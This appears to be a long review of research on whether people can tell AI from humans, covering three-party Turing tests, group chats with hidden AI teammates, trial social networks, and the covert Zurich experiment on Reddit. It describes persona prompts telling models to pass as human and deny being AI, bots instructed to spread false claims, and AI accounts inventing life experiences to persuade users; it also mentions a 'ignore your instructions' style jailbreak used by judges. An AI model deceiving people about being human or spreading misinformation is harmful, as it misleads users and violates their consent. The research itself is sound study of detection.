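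Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with two prompts each. The short one told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt also gave the model a character. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) reprints the wording, which describes a 19-year-old who likes internet culture and video games, is "a bit nerdy and introverted", and doesn't try very hard to convince anyone. Jones and Bergen had picked this prompt after trying five prompts and seven models. They also delayed the AI's messages according to length, so that speed wouldn't give it away.

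The table gives each AI's win rate against the human partner:

| AI | Persona prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | – | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, GPT-4.5, one of the best models of early 2025, was not significantly harder to spot than ELIZA, a sixty-year-old program, in either sample. With it, judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human over real people more than half the time, and the result was statistically significant in both samples. LLaMa with the prompt reached significance only in the Prolific sample.

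The undergraduates were better than the Prolific participants at spotting each of the AIs. They asked more questions about logic and maths, but they also did better with nearly every other kind of question, so their choice of questions doesn't explain the difference. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could test each other on shared knowledge, such as current slang or where to get lunch on campus. Age may also have mattered. The students were 21 on average and the Prolific participants 39, so on Prolific a person of about 40 was often competing with an AI posing as a 19-year-old. Even so, the students judged GPT-4.5 to be the human, over a fellow student, in more than two thirds of games.

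### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and a fifteen-minute limit. Judges could no longer stop early, and the 396 games had a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. GPT-5's lead over real people was borderline significant, but judges were clearly no better than chance at telling the human from GPT-5 or LLaMa.

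Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure did not cause their first result. That seems right, although the extra time may have helped judges a little. LLaMa's win rate was 9 percentage points lower in the longer games than in the five-minute games on Prolific, and ELIZA's was 11 points lower. Either drop on its own could be due to chance, and the judges in the longer games were different people, recruited later.

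### How a machine can seem more human than people do

An AI can seem more human than a real person because judges can't directly observe whether a partner is human. They compare each partner with their own ideas of how people and AIs write. An AI that writes the way they expect a person to, and not the way they expect an AI to, can beat a real person who happens to be stiff, brief or oddly formal that day. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI.

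*Cultural Competence in Context* describes a Finnish test in which judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. They gave this reason for 23 interim judgements, of which 2 were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. They did so poorly because the more colloquial answer usually came from ChatGPT 5.2. In earlier games of the same type, where people pretended to belong to a group, language had been the most reliable giveaway.

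A win rate of 73% is also within human range. If real people competed against each other for the judge's vote, some would win much more often than others. GPT-4.5 with its persona did about as well as a person who comes across as more human than roughly three quarters of the population. The human participants also had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen note that these participants might have matched the model if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

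In UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, not by showing how much they knew.

### Two-party tests

Most earlier experiments used a simpler design, in which the judge talks to one partner, either a person or an AI, and says which it was. The largest was an online game that the company AI21 Labs ran in 2023. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people played it in its first month. Chats lasted two minutes, with messages of up to 100 characters, so each side usually sent four or five. The bots ran on GPT-4 and other models, and the company gave them names, jobs, moods and the day's local news. Some left the chat if a player offended them. Players recognised 60% of the bots and 73% of the humans.

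Jannai and colleagues compared their results with Turing's remark that by about 2000 an average judge would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this was only a prediction, though people often treat it as the pass mark. Turing's standard was whether judges would be wrong about a machine as often as about a man pretending to be a woman.

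*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), also by Jones and Bergen, used five-minute chats on a public website. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, judges took GPT-4 with its best prompt for human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes a later controlled experiment with 500 Prolific participants. The published version, by Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) under the same title, added a group of undergraduates, who faced GPT-4o with the same prompt.

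Two-party results look different once the verdicts on real people are taken into account. In this table, the values of d′ are calculated from the two columns before them:

| Judges | AI | AI judged human | People judged human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online players, 2023 | Several models | 40% | 73% | 0.9 |
| Website visitors, 2023 | GPT-4, best prompt | 50% | 66% | 0.4 |
| Prolific, 2024 | ELIZA | 22% | 67% | 1.2 |
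| Prolific, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 50% | 67% | 0.4 |
| Prolific, 2024 | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | 0.3 |
| Undergraduates, 2025 | GPT-4o | 77% | 71% | −0.2 |

In 2024, Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4 as passing because judges called it human about half the time. But a separate group of judges, randomly assigned to talk to real people, called them human two thirds of the time, so judges could tell the two apart to some extent. The difference corresponds to a d′ (a measure of how well judges distinguish the two) of 0.34. By the standard formula for paired comparisons, a judge who saw GPT-4 and a person side by side would pick the person about 60% of the time. The result of a two-party test depends on how readily the judge calls a partner human, and a trusting judge will pass nearly any AI. A three-party test removes the effect of that leniency because the judge knows that exactly one partner is human and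 has to choose.

Many players in "Human or Not" pretended to be bots for fun, and "As an AI language model" was among the most common phrases in messages from humans. Each player who succeeded was a human mistaken for a bot, so humans would probably have been easier to tell from bots if they had all behaved normally.

### What judges asked

Judges in the three-party test made small talk about jobs and daily life in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings or humour in half. In 19% they asked directly whether their partner was human. Only 12% of games included the kind of question Turing had imagined, about knowledge or reasoning.

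The judges who were right most often typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, for example by telling it to ignore everything it had been told before. Few judges tried either, and those who did may just have been better judges. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Models are trained on a lot of text about experiences such as being in love, so they can easily answer questions about them.

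In the 2024 test, though, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, and those who asked about logic or maths 78%. So a question that works against one model and prompt may fail against the next. These effects can also be small. In "Human or Not", players who asked for things that an AI normally refuses to do recognised 65% of bots, compared with 60% overall. Those who brought up wars and other geopolitical conflicts recognised 68%, perhaps because the bots hadn't been given enough news about them. Players who commented on spelling recognised only 55%. The bots had been told to make typos, and Jannai and colleagues suspect that these players noticed one and took it as proof of a human.

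The reasons judges gave for their verdicts are consistent with this. In the three-party test, 27% of the reasons concerned style and 23% the flow of the conversation, and many were gut feelings. For the more accurate verdicts, judges tended to cite how directly a partner dealt with questions, or something the partner didn't know. Ignorance is a useful clue because an AI playing a teenager sometimes fails to hide how much it knows.

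People who said they understood LLMs and people who often used chatbots were not measurably more accurate than others in the five-minute games, the fifteen-minute games or the 2024 test. One likely reason is that people who use ChatGPT every day learn to recognize its usual style, which the persona prompt is meant to remove. Participants also rated their own knowledge, which is a poor measure of it, and neither sample was chosen for expertise.

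Some evidence suggests that experience can help people spot an AI. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that experienced judges and those familiar with LLMs did better in one of the earlier tests, apparently the public one of 2023. After every game in that test, players learned whether their partner was a human or an AI, so they could find out which of their hunches were wrong. When Zhao and colleagues asked people to pick GPT-5's answer from a written pair, frequent chatbot users did better, though they had no advantage when asked to pick the human's. Practice with feedback may help where general knowledge doesn't, but Jones and Bergen have not yet tested this in the three-party game.

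### Objections to the result

The strongest challenge to claims that AI can pass as human in conversation comes from *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025). The study, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, followed Turing's instructions as closely as possible. Judges sat in a separate room and had no time limit. In 37 games against GPT-4-Turbo, only one judge failed to identify the machine. In another 37 games, in which a man pretended to be a woman, judges were right only 16 times.

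Temtsin and colleagues' prompt is a more likely reason than time limits for why they got the opposite result from other researchers. It instructed GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language and also to make frequent grammatical errors, an unusual combination for a student chatting. Jones and Bergen's models also did badly without a good persona. Temtsin and colleagues attribute the difference to the short time limits in other studies, since their own games against the machine lasted fourteen minutes on average. But judges who took longer were not more accurate, and GPT-5 and LLaMa still did well over fifteen minutes. The 36 correct verdicts show that a weakly disguised older model is easy to detect, which doesn't contradict the 73%.

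The dependence on a single prompt is a fair objection if the question is whether these models think. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some kind of instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. They accept that the models couldn't work out how to seem human without instructions, and that researchers should find out which features of a prompt matter. The objection matters little for AI persona accounts, because whoever runs the account writes the prompt and can revise it until it works.

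Temtsin and colleagues also complain that some personas lower the judge's expectations. In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of judges that it was human by playing a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, whose bad English and gaps in knowledge seemed natural. The persona of an introverted teenager who isn't trying very hard has the same effect to a lesser degree. Such personas make the test easier for the machine, but anyone setting up a fake account can use them too.

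Judges also had little at stake. Jones and Bergen say that incentives might make people more discerning, but leave testing this to future work. Jakesch and colleagues found that paying people for correct answers about dating profiles didn't make them more accurate. Those people could only read a text, though, and someone paid to judge a live chat might well ask harder questions.

All the judges were also lay people. Jones and Bergen defend this as the standard reading of Turing. Temtsin and colleagues, who excluded computer science students from these games, cite his remark that judges should not be experts on machines. Ordinary users are the right people to test if the question is who gets fooled on social media. It is still an open question whether specialists in AI or psychology could reliably spot the machine.

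### Newer models

Stronger models than GPT-5 now exist, but a stronger model does not necessarily pass as human more often. On Prolific, GPT-5 won 59% of its games, while the older GPT-4.5 won 76% with the same persona prompt. The longer games may explain part of the difference, since LLaMa's win rate also fell. Companies also train models to be helpful, accurate assistants, which may make them worse at imitating casual human conversation.

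The trend is the opposite for written answers, where the models did not have to sustain a conversation. Zhao and colleagues found that people's sensitivity (d′) was 1.36 when they looked for GPT-4's answer in a pair and 1.10 when they looked for the human's. Both figures were much lower with GPT-5.

The newest model in any of these live text tests is ChatGPT 5.2, used in the Finnish test of May 2026. The researchers had expected it to fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and spoken Finnish differs a good deal from written Finnish. Judges sent a question to both partners and saw both answers together, with no time limit, and games took 30 to 100 minutes. The judges did no better than chance, but with only 36 games, the result is also compatible with their being right in up to two thirds of the cases they decided.

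In that test, ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own prompt. The researchers asked it for instructions that would make a language model imitate a human credibly, and added only a target length taken from the human's answer. It proposed a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and is sometimes evasive. ChatGPT 5.2 could evidently work out how to appear human when asked, although Bergen said in the announcement of the San Diego results that models could appear human but were less able to work out what that would take.

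AI may still be easier to recognise in speech than in text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations. People correctly classified 84% of the dialogues with a machine and 70% of those between two humans, which gives a d′ of about 1.5.

### What carries over to social media

On social media, the experiments most closely match a private text chat with a stranger that lasts a few minutes. They give fairly direct evidence that an AI with a good persona will usually pass as human in such a chat. Because judges in these tests are looking for a machine, Jones and Bergen considered their 2024 results a likely lower bound on how often AI could deceive people who aren't looking for one.

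The exact percentages don't apply to social media. The 73% win rate comes from a test in which judges had to choose between two partners, but a person who gets a message from a stranger has no second partner to compare. The judges' most effective methods are also awkward in real life. Few people would reply to a friendly message with random letters, and a human stranger who got such a reply might well stop writing.

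Many users only read an account's exchanges with others. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, gave 109 students transcripts from the 2023 website. These readers correctly told human from AI 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the judges who had asked the questions. They judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human in 78% of cases and real people to be human in 58%. Some of the gap in accuracy may reflect who took part, since the original judges had come through social media and the readers were undergraduates. But the readers recognised ELIZA 85% of the time, so they were paying attention. Asking questions seems to help, and readers seem to benefit little from someone else's questions.

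Other differences make it harder for an AI to pass as human outside the laboratory. In these tests it only had to seem human for a few minutes. An account used to seek money or votes has to raise the subject, which can make people suspicious even if the writing is perfect. It may also have to stay consistent through a week of messages, or in a group where several people can compare what it has told them.

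## Group discussions and trial social networks with hidden AI members

An AI posing as a person in a group has to convince several people at once, and anyone who doubts it can compare it with the real people in the same conversation. In the experiments so far, this has done very little to help adults spot the AI.

### Two early trial networks

Researchers at the University of Notre Dame had people and AI accounts discuss world politics on a private server running Mastodon, free software that works much like Twitter. The experiment had three four-day rounds, each with a different model behind the AI accounts: GPT-4, Meta's Llama-2-Chat and Anthropic's Claude 2 (University of Notre Dame, *AI Among Us*, 2024). Participants knew that some accounts were AI, but not how many (Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner, *LLMs Among Us*, 2024). After each round they said which accounts they thought were AI,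 and they were right 42% of the time.

The university gives no chance level, but one can estimate it. Radivojevic and colleagues report that 36 people and 30 AI accounts took part in all. If each round had an equal share, every participant had about 10 AI accounts and 11 other people to judge. Guessing would then be right 48 to 52% of the time, depending on how often the guesser said "AI". A score of 42% is somewhat worse than that. The human participants were also playing assigned characters, so some of them may have sounded unnatural and drawn suspicion for that reason. With so few judges, luck may account for the rest. (The later readers of these threads, who also scored 42%, judged single replies, so the two scores don't mean the same thing.)

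The AI accounts wrote 2,566 replies, about 86 each, while the people wrote 459, about 13 each. That difference should have been an easy clue to use, and people would probably have beaten 42% by suspecting the busiest accounts.

The choice of model for the accounts made little or no difference. Paul Brenner, the senior researcher, had expected Llama 2 to do worse because it is smaller, but a smaller model is evidently good enough to write short social media comments.

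The researchers modelled ten personas on earlier accounts, partly run by people, that had successfully spread misinformation. Two of the least detected were women who shared their political opinions and were organised and capable of strategic thinking. Their role was to make a "significant impact on society by spreading misinformation on social media". The researchers concluded that an AI told to be good at spreading misinformation is also good at hiding that it is an AI. Two personas out of ten are weak evidence for this, because some personas had to be detected least often, and these two may have differed from the others in several ways at once.

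*Sleeper Social Bots* (Doshi, Novacic and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial on a similar server at the University of Southern California. In March and April 2024, students spent 20 minutes discussing an invented ballot measure, Proposition 86, which would ban children under 13 from having social media accounts. They typically shared the server with five bots running on GPT-4 Turbo and five members of the research team. The team members posted true statements in favour of the measure. The researchers instructed the bots to spread five false claims against it, for example that it would lead to a national database of social media users.

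Before acting, each bot read roughly thirty recent posts and reasoned about what to do next. The bots adapted their claims to what people said. When a tester wrote that young children shouldn't be on social media every day, a bot called Avery disagreed, saying that social media was "where I found my people", an experience that wasn't in its prompt.

The researchers listened to the students' reactions while they were online and heard no sign that anyone had noticed the bots. Few studies try to catch suspicion before asking about it. Students who tried to pick out the bots afterwards were mostly wrong. But Doshi and colleagues report no detection rates and describe their sample as small, so the trial shows only that a group of students can miss such bots. Students might have noticed them in a longer session, because the bots kept returning to Proposition 86, which the researchers found a bit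 robotic when they read the whole discussion. The bots also switched languages without comment when a user abruptly did so.

### Ten minutes with undisclosed teammates

Yan and colleagues provide much better numbers. They recruited 905 adults through Prolific to chat by text in groups of three for ten minutes, and analysed answers from 786 after excluding incomplete or unusable sessions. Each group ranked items for surviving a plane crash in winter, decided whom a self-driving car should save, or made up a film plot. Groups contained three people, two people and an AI, or one person and two AIs. Members appeared as Kevin, Stuart and Bob, and the researchers told participants only that they would be working with other participants.

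Yan and colleagues prompted the AI agents to write informal messages of up to 20 words, with some spelling mistakes and no em dashes, and to casually deny being AI if asked. Some agents encouraged the others and some contradicted them. Each agent checked the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50% chance of posting a message, or roughly twelve messages in ten minutes. No agent could post more than three messages in a row. The sessions took place in August and September 2025. The researchers don't name the language model in their description of the agents.

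After the chat, participants said whether each teammate was human or AI, or that they weren't sure:

| Teammate was | Judged AI | Judged human | Not sure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 217 (32%) | 358 (52%) | 110 (16%) | 685 |
| Human | 245 (28%) | 495 (56%) | 147 (17%) | 887 |

The two rows are almost alike, and d′ was 0.12. Leaving out the "not sure" answers raises the hit rate to 38% and the false-alarm rate to 33%, but d′ stays at 0.12. The confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.26, so participants may have had a slight ability to tell AI from human. Their ratings of teammates also suggest some ability, though too little to be of much use. On a seven-point scale of how human each teammate seemed, AI teammates averaged 5.10 and humans 5.40, a small but statistically significant difference.

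The task made no clear difference to how well participants could spot the AI. Sensitivity (d′) was 0.22 for the film plot, 0.15 for the survival ranking and −0.02 for the self-driving car, none distinguishable from zero. Making the AI disagreeable didn't help participants spot it either. In groups of two people and one AI, d′ was 0.02 when the agent contradicted people and −0.07 when it encouraged them. Participants did notice how the agents behaved, rating the encouraging ones 5.77 out of 7 for supportiveness and the contradicting ones 4.47.

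Two of the three tasks were about AI, including the film plot, which had to centre on an artificial general intelligence. This could have made participants more likely to suspect that a teammate was AI. If so, the effect was small, because participants labelled 26% of humans as AI in the survival task and 28 to 29% in the two tasks about AI.

Participants leaned towards answering "human". Yan and colleagues call this bias slight because their measure of it, β, was 1.065, where 1 is neutral. However, β equals e raised to the power of c × d′, where c is the response criterion and d′ is the ability to tell AI from humans. β is therefore always close to 1 when d′ is close to zero, however strong the bias. Excluding "not sure" answers, c is about 0.4, which is a clear reluctance to say "AI". That fits the idea that people presume their partners are human, although the researchers' question had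 already raised the possibility that they were not.

Yan and colleagues also conclude that nearly everybody was bad at telling AI teammates from human ones, and that there was no small group of skilled detectors. They calculated d′ for each participant and found no relation to knowledge of AI, personality, age or education. But each participant judged only two teammates, too few to distinguish skill from luck. Such noisy scores would hide most real differences between people, so it remains unclear from this experiment whether some people are good at it.

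### The cues people missed

The paper's central finding is that the AI teammates were easy to identify from their messages. Yan and colleagues measured ten features of each teammate's messages, such as vocabulary, tone and reply time. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns such features into a probability that the teammate is AI, and tested it on groups they had not used to fit it.

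In 149 groups of two people and one AI, the formula identified the AI 95.3% of the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing. Without the two features that measured reply times, it identified the AI 96.6% of the time. Its AUC was 0.983, which means a randomly chosen AI teammate would get a higher score than a randomly chosen human one 98.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the standard conversion for paired comparisons, this corresponds to a d′ of about 3, compared with 0.12 for the participants.

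In these groups, the AI agents used fewer function words (small grammatical words such as "the" and "of"), a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone. They also used more conversational expressions, such as "yeah" and "okay". The prompts required casual language in at least 90% of messages, and the agents seem to have overused it.

Participants were less likely to call a teammate AI if the teammate wrote conversationally, even though conversational writing was a sign of AI. They were also more likely to suspect teammates who replied quickly, but reply speed didn't reliably distinguish AI from humans in the mixed groups. Across all the groups, the AI agents were, if anything, slower.

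Their written explanations had the same problem. Words such as "fast", "quick", "repeating" and "script" were typical of explanations for "AI" verdicts, and also of explanations for wrong verdicts. Competent people can also answer quickly and repeat themselves, so real humans were suspected too. About 60% of the explanations only described, in general terms, how human or fluent the teammate had seemed.

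Even the mistaken rules don't explain the verdicts well. Yan and colleagues tried to predict from the same ten features whether a participant would say "AI" or "human", but the AUC was 0.527, barely better than guessing. Verdicts correlated with how human and trustworthy a teammate had seemed, and those impressions were almost unrelated to the measured features.

Comparing the formula with the participants is somewhat unfair to the participants. The formula was trained on labelled examples of the same agents, all running on nearly the same prompt, whereas participants had probably never knowingly encountered one. When the formula was used to pick the AI from a group of three, exactly one member was known to be AI, but participants didn't know that there were any. A different model or prompt might well leave different traces, and the formula would then have to be retrained.

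People also probably couldn't use the best cues even if they knew them. Few could keep track of how often somebody writes "the" while arguing about whether to keep the whisky or the compass. The conversations contained enough information to identify the AI, but a more attentive person might still have missed it.

### One experiment in several papers

Yan, Han and colleagues (December 2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, report a hit rate of 30.8% and a false-alarm rate of 27.6% from the same three tasks and the same kinds of groups as the May 2026 paper. The participants are also largely the same people, so these results are not an independent replication. The 2025 paper describes 905 participants, and its table of their characteristics is identical to the May 2026 paper's table of recruits. Both list 438 men, 464 women and 3 others, with the same counts for age, region,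 employment and education.

The December paper also includes groups where one AI encouraged people and another contradicted them, and it mainly examines how the agents affected group climate. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) prints the same prompt for the encouraging agents and may draw on the same sessions. Until somebody repeats the work with new participants, these papers should count as one experiment.

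### Suspicion where there was no AI

In November 2026, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee had 221 marketing students at an American university discuss Thanksgiving memories on a website resembling Reddit, for extra credit (*AI-human hybrid conversations*, 2026). They divided the students among nine threads. Three threads contained only people, three also had AI agents without personas, and three had both people and AI agents with personas built from the writing styles of real Reddit users. The agents probably ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which the researchers used for the paper's simulated discussions.

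Each thread with AI had four agents, and after every two human comments the software gave one agent a chance to respond. Both people and agents had invented names, and the agents were not labeled as AI. However, the consent form told all students, including those in threads without AI, that AI might take part.

Afterwards, the students answered whether they thought anyone in their discussion was AI:

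| Thread | Students who answered | Thought someone was AI |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 71 | 61% |
| With AI, no persona | 67 | 66% |
| With AI, persona | 70 | 64% |

Most students suspected an AI whether or not there was one. For whole threads, the hit rate is about 65% and the false-alarm rate 61%, which gives a d′ of about 0.1. This is very close to Yan and colleagues' result but less certain, because the 4-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 14 points.

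The 61% isn't directly comparable with the 28% of humans whom Yan and colleagues' participants called AI, because it counts students who suspected anyone in a thread of about 25 people, not a particular teammate. If each of 25 members independently struck 4% of readers as artificial, 64% of readers would suspect at least one of them. The warning may have made students more suspicious, but these figures can't show whether it did.

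The AI agents wrote about a third of the comments in their threads. Those without a persona asked a question in 68% of their comments and used "I" or "my" in only 7%, which was unusual for a discussion of people's own Thanksgivings. Agents with personas used "I" or "my" in 94%. Even so, students were about equally likely to suspect an AI in either kind of thread.

Reply speed could help identify the agents here, unlike in the three-person chats. In the threads without AI, nobody received a reply within five minutes, whereas the agents could answer while a student was still on the page. But each student saw only one thread, so they couldn't know how slowly people normally replied.

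The threads stayed open for four days, but students answered the question about AI after their first visit, which could be as short as six minutes, and didn't have to answer again if they came back. Those who arrived early had seen few AI comments. Students also weren't asked whom they suspected, so some who correctly suspected AI in their thread may have had a real person in mind.

Chakraborty and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether AI could improve a discussion. The share of students who posted and got no reply fell from 63% without AI to 27% with the plain agents and 21% with the personas. The students' own posts also covered a wider range of topics. Students in threads with plain agents felt more heard, rating this 5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.5 in threads without AI.

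### Children who played repeatedly

The only group that clearly improved was American middle school students. In *Detecting AI Impostors*, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) had them play a game in which three to five children chat with an equal number of AI doubles, each imitating one of the children. Everyone has a code name. In each round, the players chat for 100 seconds and then vote on whom to remove, which takes a majority. The children win by voting out all the AIs. Games in the study lasted up to three rounds.

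The doubles ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. For every new message, the software checked whether the double should answer. If so, it drafted a reply and then rewrote it to match how the imitated child had been typing. On the second day of a summer camp, the doubles also used interview sheets about the children's slang and favourite topics.

The children still became more accurate with practice. At first they relied on how the messages were written, but later they relied more on what they knew about each other and their surroundings. They also used the fact that an AI has no body.

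These children had several advantages over the adults in the other experiments. They knew that half of the players were AI, they could discuss their suspicions, and a screen at the end of each game showed them who had been who. Each child could also recognise one double immediately, because it claimed to be that child. The study doesn't show how much each advantage helped. Feedback alone hadn't helped adults judge self-descriptions in the study by Jakesch and colleagues, so the shared knowledge was probably important.

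However, shared knowledge doesn't reliably expose an AI. Schumacher and colleagues cite another study in which close friends and family failed to identify an AI imitation 44% of the time. Most strangers on social media share even less knowledge, though members of a local group or small hobby forum could ask about last week's meeting.

### How close these come to a real platform

The experiments differ in what participants knew, how long they had and what they could look at:

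| Experiment | Warning about AI | Time before judging | What participants could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Notre Dame | AI was present | Four days | Profiles and up to four days of posts |
| Doshi and colleagues | Apparently none | 20 minutes | Names and posts from the session |
| Yan and colleagues | None | 10 minutes | A first name and the chat |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | AI might be present | Six minutes or more | An invented name and the thread |
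| Schumacher and colleagues | AI was present | Rounds of 100 seconds | A code name and the chat |

Yan and colleagues write that their setup closely mirrors Reddit or X, but it resembles them in little beyond its text-only format and the lack of a warning about AI members. Users of those platforms don't normally have to solve a problem with two strangers in ten minutes, and they can read an account's earlier posts.

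The Notre Dame server came closest to a real platform because it was a working social network where accounts had profiles and people could follow a discussion for days. But its 42% figure is one of the hardest to apply elsewhere, because the models date from 2023, nearly half of the accounts were AI, and the participants were playing characters themselves and knew they would have to identify the AI accounts.

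The consent form in the Thanksgiving experiment may have put participants in the most realistic frame of mind, because many social media users now know that AI accounts exist but not whether any are in the thread they are reading.

No AI account in these experiments had a history longer than four days. An older account has had more time to contradict itself, but a few years of ordinary posts about football and the weather might also convince a doubtful reader that it belongs to a person.

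## The covert experiment on Reddit's r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI persona accounts on Reddit without users' knowledge or consent. Some accounts stayed active for months, far longer than any in the trial networks. The conditions were much more realistic than in a laboratory, but the researchers were measuring persuasion, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about detection.

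The researchers chose r/changemyview, a forum with about 3.8 million subscribers. A user posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it, and every direct reply has to challenge some part of it. If a comment makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta" (Δ). The forum bans undisclosed AI comments.

The researchers have remained anonymous, and they dropped the study before publication. Most of what is known about their methods and results comes from a short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

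### How the accounts produced a comment

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with web search, first checked whether replying to each new post would require knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers skipped posts that required it, because their models might lack information about those events. Software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and reading difficulty.

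In the generic condition, the models received only the title and text of the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions for this step, which suggested looking for mentions of parenting as a clue to age and of local sports teams as a clue to location. In the community-aligned condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained further on comments that had earned deltas. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the replies in the other two conditions.

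AI wrote all the comments, producing 16 candidate replies to each post. An AI judge compared the candidates in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one remained. A researcher checked that the winner wasn't harmful or unethical, and an account posted it after a random delay of at least 10 minutes, centred on 15.

In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, Willison quotes a planned prompt that allowed the models to make up a persona and past experiences but told them not to lie about "facts and real events".

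### How many comments and accounts

Sources give different totals, partly because they counted different things. The draft covers comments on 1,061 posts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, while the forum's moderators report about 1,700 comments. Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analysed 1,532 comments that the moderators later released, which 33 accounts had posted in 1,515 discussions.

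The draft describes the experiment as still running, so it probably leaves out the last comments. The released archive covers five subreddits (Reddit forums), so some of its comments may come from outside r/changemyview. The archive has about 250 fewer comments than the highest total, and nobody has explained the gap.

According to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, the researchers said they had tried to launch 34 accounts and that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks. A shadow-banned account can still post, but other users don't see its posts. Most news reports mention the remaining 13 accounts.

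The researchers reported that these 13 accounts made 10 to 15 posts a day. They must have meant all 13 together, because 1,783 comments over four months is about 15 a day. Each account therefore posted roughly once a day, in a forum that received about 7,000 posts daily. If these had been the only AI accounts there, AI would have written about one post in 500, a far lower share than in any of the laboratory experiments.

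Judging by the released archive, the accounts also rarely commented twice in the same discussion. The typical user saw a single comment of around 226 words and got no answer to follow-up questions. In that respect, the experiment was closer to the tests that used single posts than to a Turing test.

### Whether users noticed

The researchers write that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments, and they take this as a sign of how easily networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. But they only noted that they saw no complaints and didn't ask anyone whether an account seemed human, so the experiment has no hit rate or false-alarm rate.

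The forum's rules may have discouraged users from voicing suspicions publicly. Rule 3 restricts accusations of bad faith against other users. When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, they expected readers to wonder how they could discuss fake AI accounts without breaking this rule, so they wrote in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that it "does not prevent you from discussing fake AI accounts" in that thread. During the experiment, a user who suspected an account would have risked breaking the rule by saying so in a reply. Users could still report the account privately to the moderators, but the researchers wouldn't have seen the report.

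At least one user suspected an account but didn't report it. Logan MacGregor, who became a moderator shortly before the researchers came forward, describes this in Community Signal's *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment*. While still an ordinary member, he noticed an account that kept appearing in the same discussions as he did. He concluded that it was a bot and thought it was part of a foreign government's misinformation campaign, although its comments made little sense as propaganda. He later felt bad about not reporting it.

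MacGregor told this story after the accounts had become public, so he may have remembered his suspicion as firmer than it was. He also doesn't mention how many real people he wrongly suspected. But his case still shows that silence in the forum didn't mean everyone believed the accounts were human.

The accounts were well received on the subreddit, collecting more than 10,000 points of "comment karma", the score Reddit calculates from other users' votes, or about six points per comment. Widespread suspicion would probably have produced more downvotes, so it seems likely that most readers never thought about AI at all. That fits truth-default theory, but the share of readers who suspected nothing can't be estimated from this experiment.

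### What Reddit's filters caught

Reddit restricted 21 of the 34 accounts (62%), according to the researchers, and so seems to have detected them better than its users did. Reddit's own statements agree with that figure but don't give a number. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) quotes Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, who wrote that the company had been able "to detect many of these fake accounts". In Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, a spokesperson said that Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed them. The moderators' announcement also mentions accounts that Reddit had already removed.

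Reddit hasn't explained how it detected the accounts. Its filters may have reacted to behaviour rather than AI text, since several new accounts that start posting long comments in one forum at about the same time may look suspicious even if humans write the comments. Lee also said Reddit had not known about the experiment. The company could easily have hidden 21 accounts as ordinary spam without realising that they were connected.

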